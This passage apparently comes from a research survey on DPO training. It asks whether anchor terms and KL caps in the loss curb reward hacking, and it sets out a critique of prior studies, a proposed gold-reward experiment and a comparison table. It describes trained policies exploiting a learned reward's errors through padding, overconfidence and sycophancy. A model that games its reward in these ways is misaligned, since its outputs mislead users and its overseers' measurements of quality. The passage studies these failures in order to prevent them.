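The cap offers little protection against common failures. In the length-penalty experiment, wrong answers to TriviaQA rose from 44% to 59%, a factor of only 1.34. Ruling out a rise that large would require $c$ below 0.03 at $\beta = 0.1$, which would leave the policy almost no room to learn. Under a looser cap, training can still exploit the learned reward's mistakes. If the cap lets a response's probability rise by a factor of up to 7.4, the policy with the highest learned reward puts all its probability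 on the top 13.5% of the reference policy's responses, as ranked by that reward.

The cap also has to hold for every response. Reward-value anchors act only on the responses that were compared, and chi-PO's limit applies to its ideal optimum, so neither guarantees a cap on the implicit reward a trained network gives to other responses.

### Other explanations for an anchor's benefit

An anchor may simply slow training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes hump-shaped quality curves as common in direct alignment, and on such a curve anything that stops a policy sooner can improve its final score. Suppose two policies follow the same gold reward curve, $d(1 - 0.1d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The reward peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$. An unanchored run that ends at $d = 8$ scores 1.6, and an anchored run that ends at $d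 = 6$ scores 2.4. A lower learning rate or earlier stopping would have produced the same 50% gain without an anchor.

The anchor may also act like a larger $\beta$. Lamparth and colleagues point out that halving the scale of a reward at a fixed $\beta$ gives the same optimal policy as doubling $\beta$. An anchor that shrinks all implicit rewards in proportion reduces good and bad changes alike, and a developer could get that effect by raising $\beta$ instead of adding a term to the loss.

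However, regularisation that is equally strong in theory can still produce policies of different quality. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared runs that periodically reset the reference policy with single runs that used a weaker KL penalty. The two should have had the same optimum, and their learned rewards were similar, but the runs with resets had significantly higher true rewards. The path that training takes can therefore matter, and an anchor could improve that path, though only an experiment can show whether it does.

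Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a larger $\beta$ isn't necessarily safer. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of $\beta$, then continued with reinforcement learning against three small reward models. They measured hacking as the cumulative amount by which the learned reward outgrew accuracy on GSM8K, each relative to its starting value. Hacking rose from 31 at the smallest $\beta$ to 43 at the middle value and 146 at the largest.

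This evidence is weak. Three results would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, and the penalty in the second stage also depended on $\beta$, so the runs differed in more than their starting points. For most of training, accuracy had grown more than the learned reward, which is the opposite of reward hacking. Sahoo and colleagues attribute reward hacking to a loss of variety in the policy's output, but the three DPO models had almost the same entropy.

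Shorter responses are another possible explanation. If DPO makes answers longer and an anchor prevents this, a judge that penalises padding will favour the anchored policy. That could be a real reduction in hacking, since padding is a common form of it. But the length-penalty experiment shows that answers can become both shorter and less accurate. In Nguyen and colleagues' runs, a length penalty didn't stop overoptimisation. Length can't explain the audio result, because every answer there was one letter.

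### A decisive experiment

A convincing test would use preference labels from a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues did. The experimenter would train DPO with several anchor strengths, including zero, at several values of $\beta$ and with several seeds, then plot each checkpoint's gold reward against its KL divergence. If the anchored and unanchored runs lie on the same curve, the anchor only limits how far the policy moves. If the anchored runs score higher at the same divergence, even among responses of similar length, the anchor does more than limit that movement. Comparison runs with a lower learning rate, and others with a supervised loss, would show whether these simpler changes have the same effect.

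Comparing implicit rewards across the shared pool of late outputs from the unanchored policy would then test how the anchor works. An anchor that targets hacking should lower the implicit reward more for responses with poor gold scores than for those with good ones. If it lowers both by the same proportion, it is acting like a larger $\beta$.

At equal KL divergence, experimenters should expect an anchor that removes the incentive for one trait to increase the other traits the reward favours. Suppose that a learned reward gives equal weight to real quality, length and confidence, and that the three are independent. If an anchor removes the incentive for length and KL divergence stays the same, quality and confidence each increase 22% more than they would without the anchor. The gold reward could therefore improve while another unwanted trait grows. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking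 at least length, confidence and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), and using at least two unrelated reference policies.

A small artificial problem could show where the probability goes. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) builds one for models that generate points in space. The reference model learns to produce points on a curved surface, where points from two bumps are labelled preferred, points from a central dip are labelled dispreferred, and the rest are unlabelled. The experimenter can then count how many points leave the dip and how many leave the surface. A test of anchors could use the same layout, but it should report the two counts separately because a combined score can hide a trade-off between them.

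Most of the existing studies lack a gold reward, a comparison at equal divergence, or both:

| Study | Anchor | Measure | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhou and colleagues, mDPO on images | Threshold for the chosen response | Hallucination | Same loss without the anchor | Fewer hallucinations |
| Cosgrove and colleagues | Threshold for the chosen response | Multiple-choice accuracy | Same loss without the anchor | 71.4%, against 64.0% without it |
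| Dhaipule and colleagues | Floor under the model's own translation | Translation checks | Same losses without the anchor | Large gain with the downward loss, none with DPO |
| Im and colleagues | Fixed total for the pair's per-token probabilities | AlpacaEval 2 | Penalty weight of zero | Higher win rate with the penalty |
| Guo and colleagues, PRO | Pull of both compared rewards towards zero | Length and win rate | DPO at the same $\beta$ | No decline during training |
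| Wang, ADPO | Frozen or moving reference policy | Artificial ranking task | Same loss without a reference | Higher score with either |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Supervised loss on the chosen response | Gold win rate against KL divergence | DPO | Still overoptimised at $\beta = 0.01$ |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Larger $\beta$ before online training | Learned reward against accuracy | Three values of $\beta$ | More measured hacking, on weak evidence |
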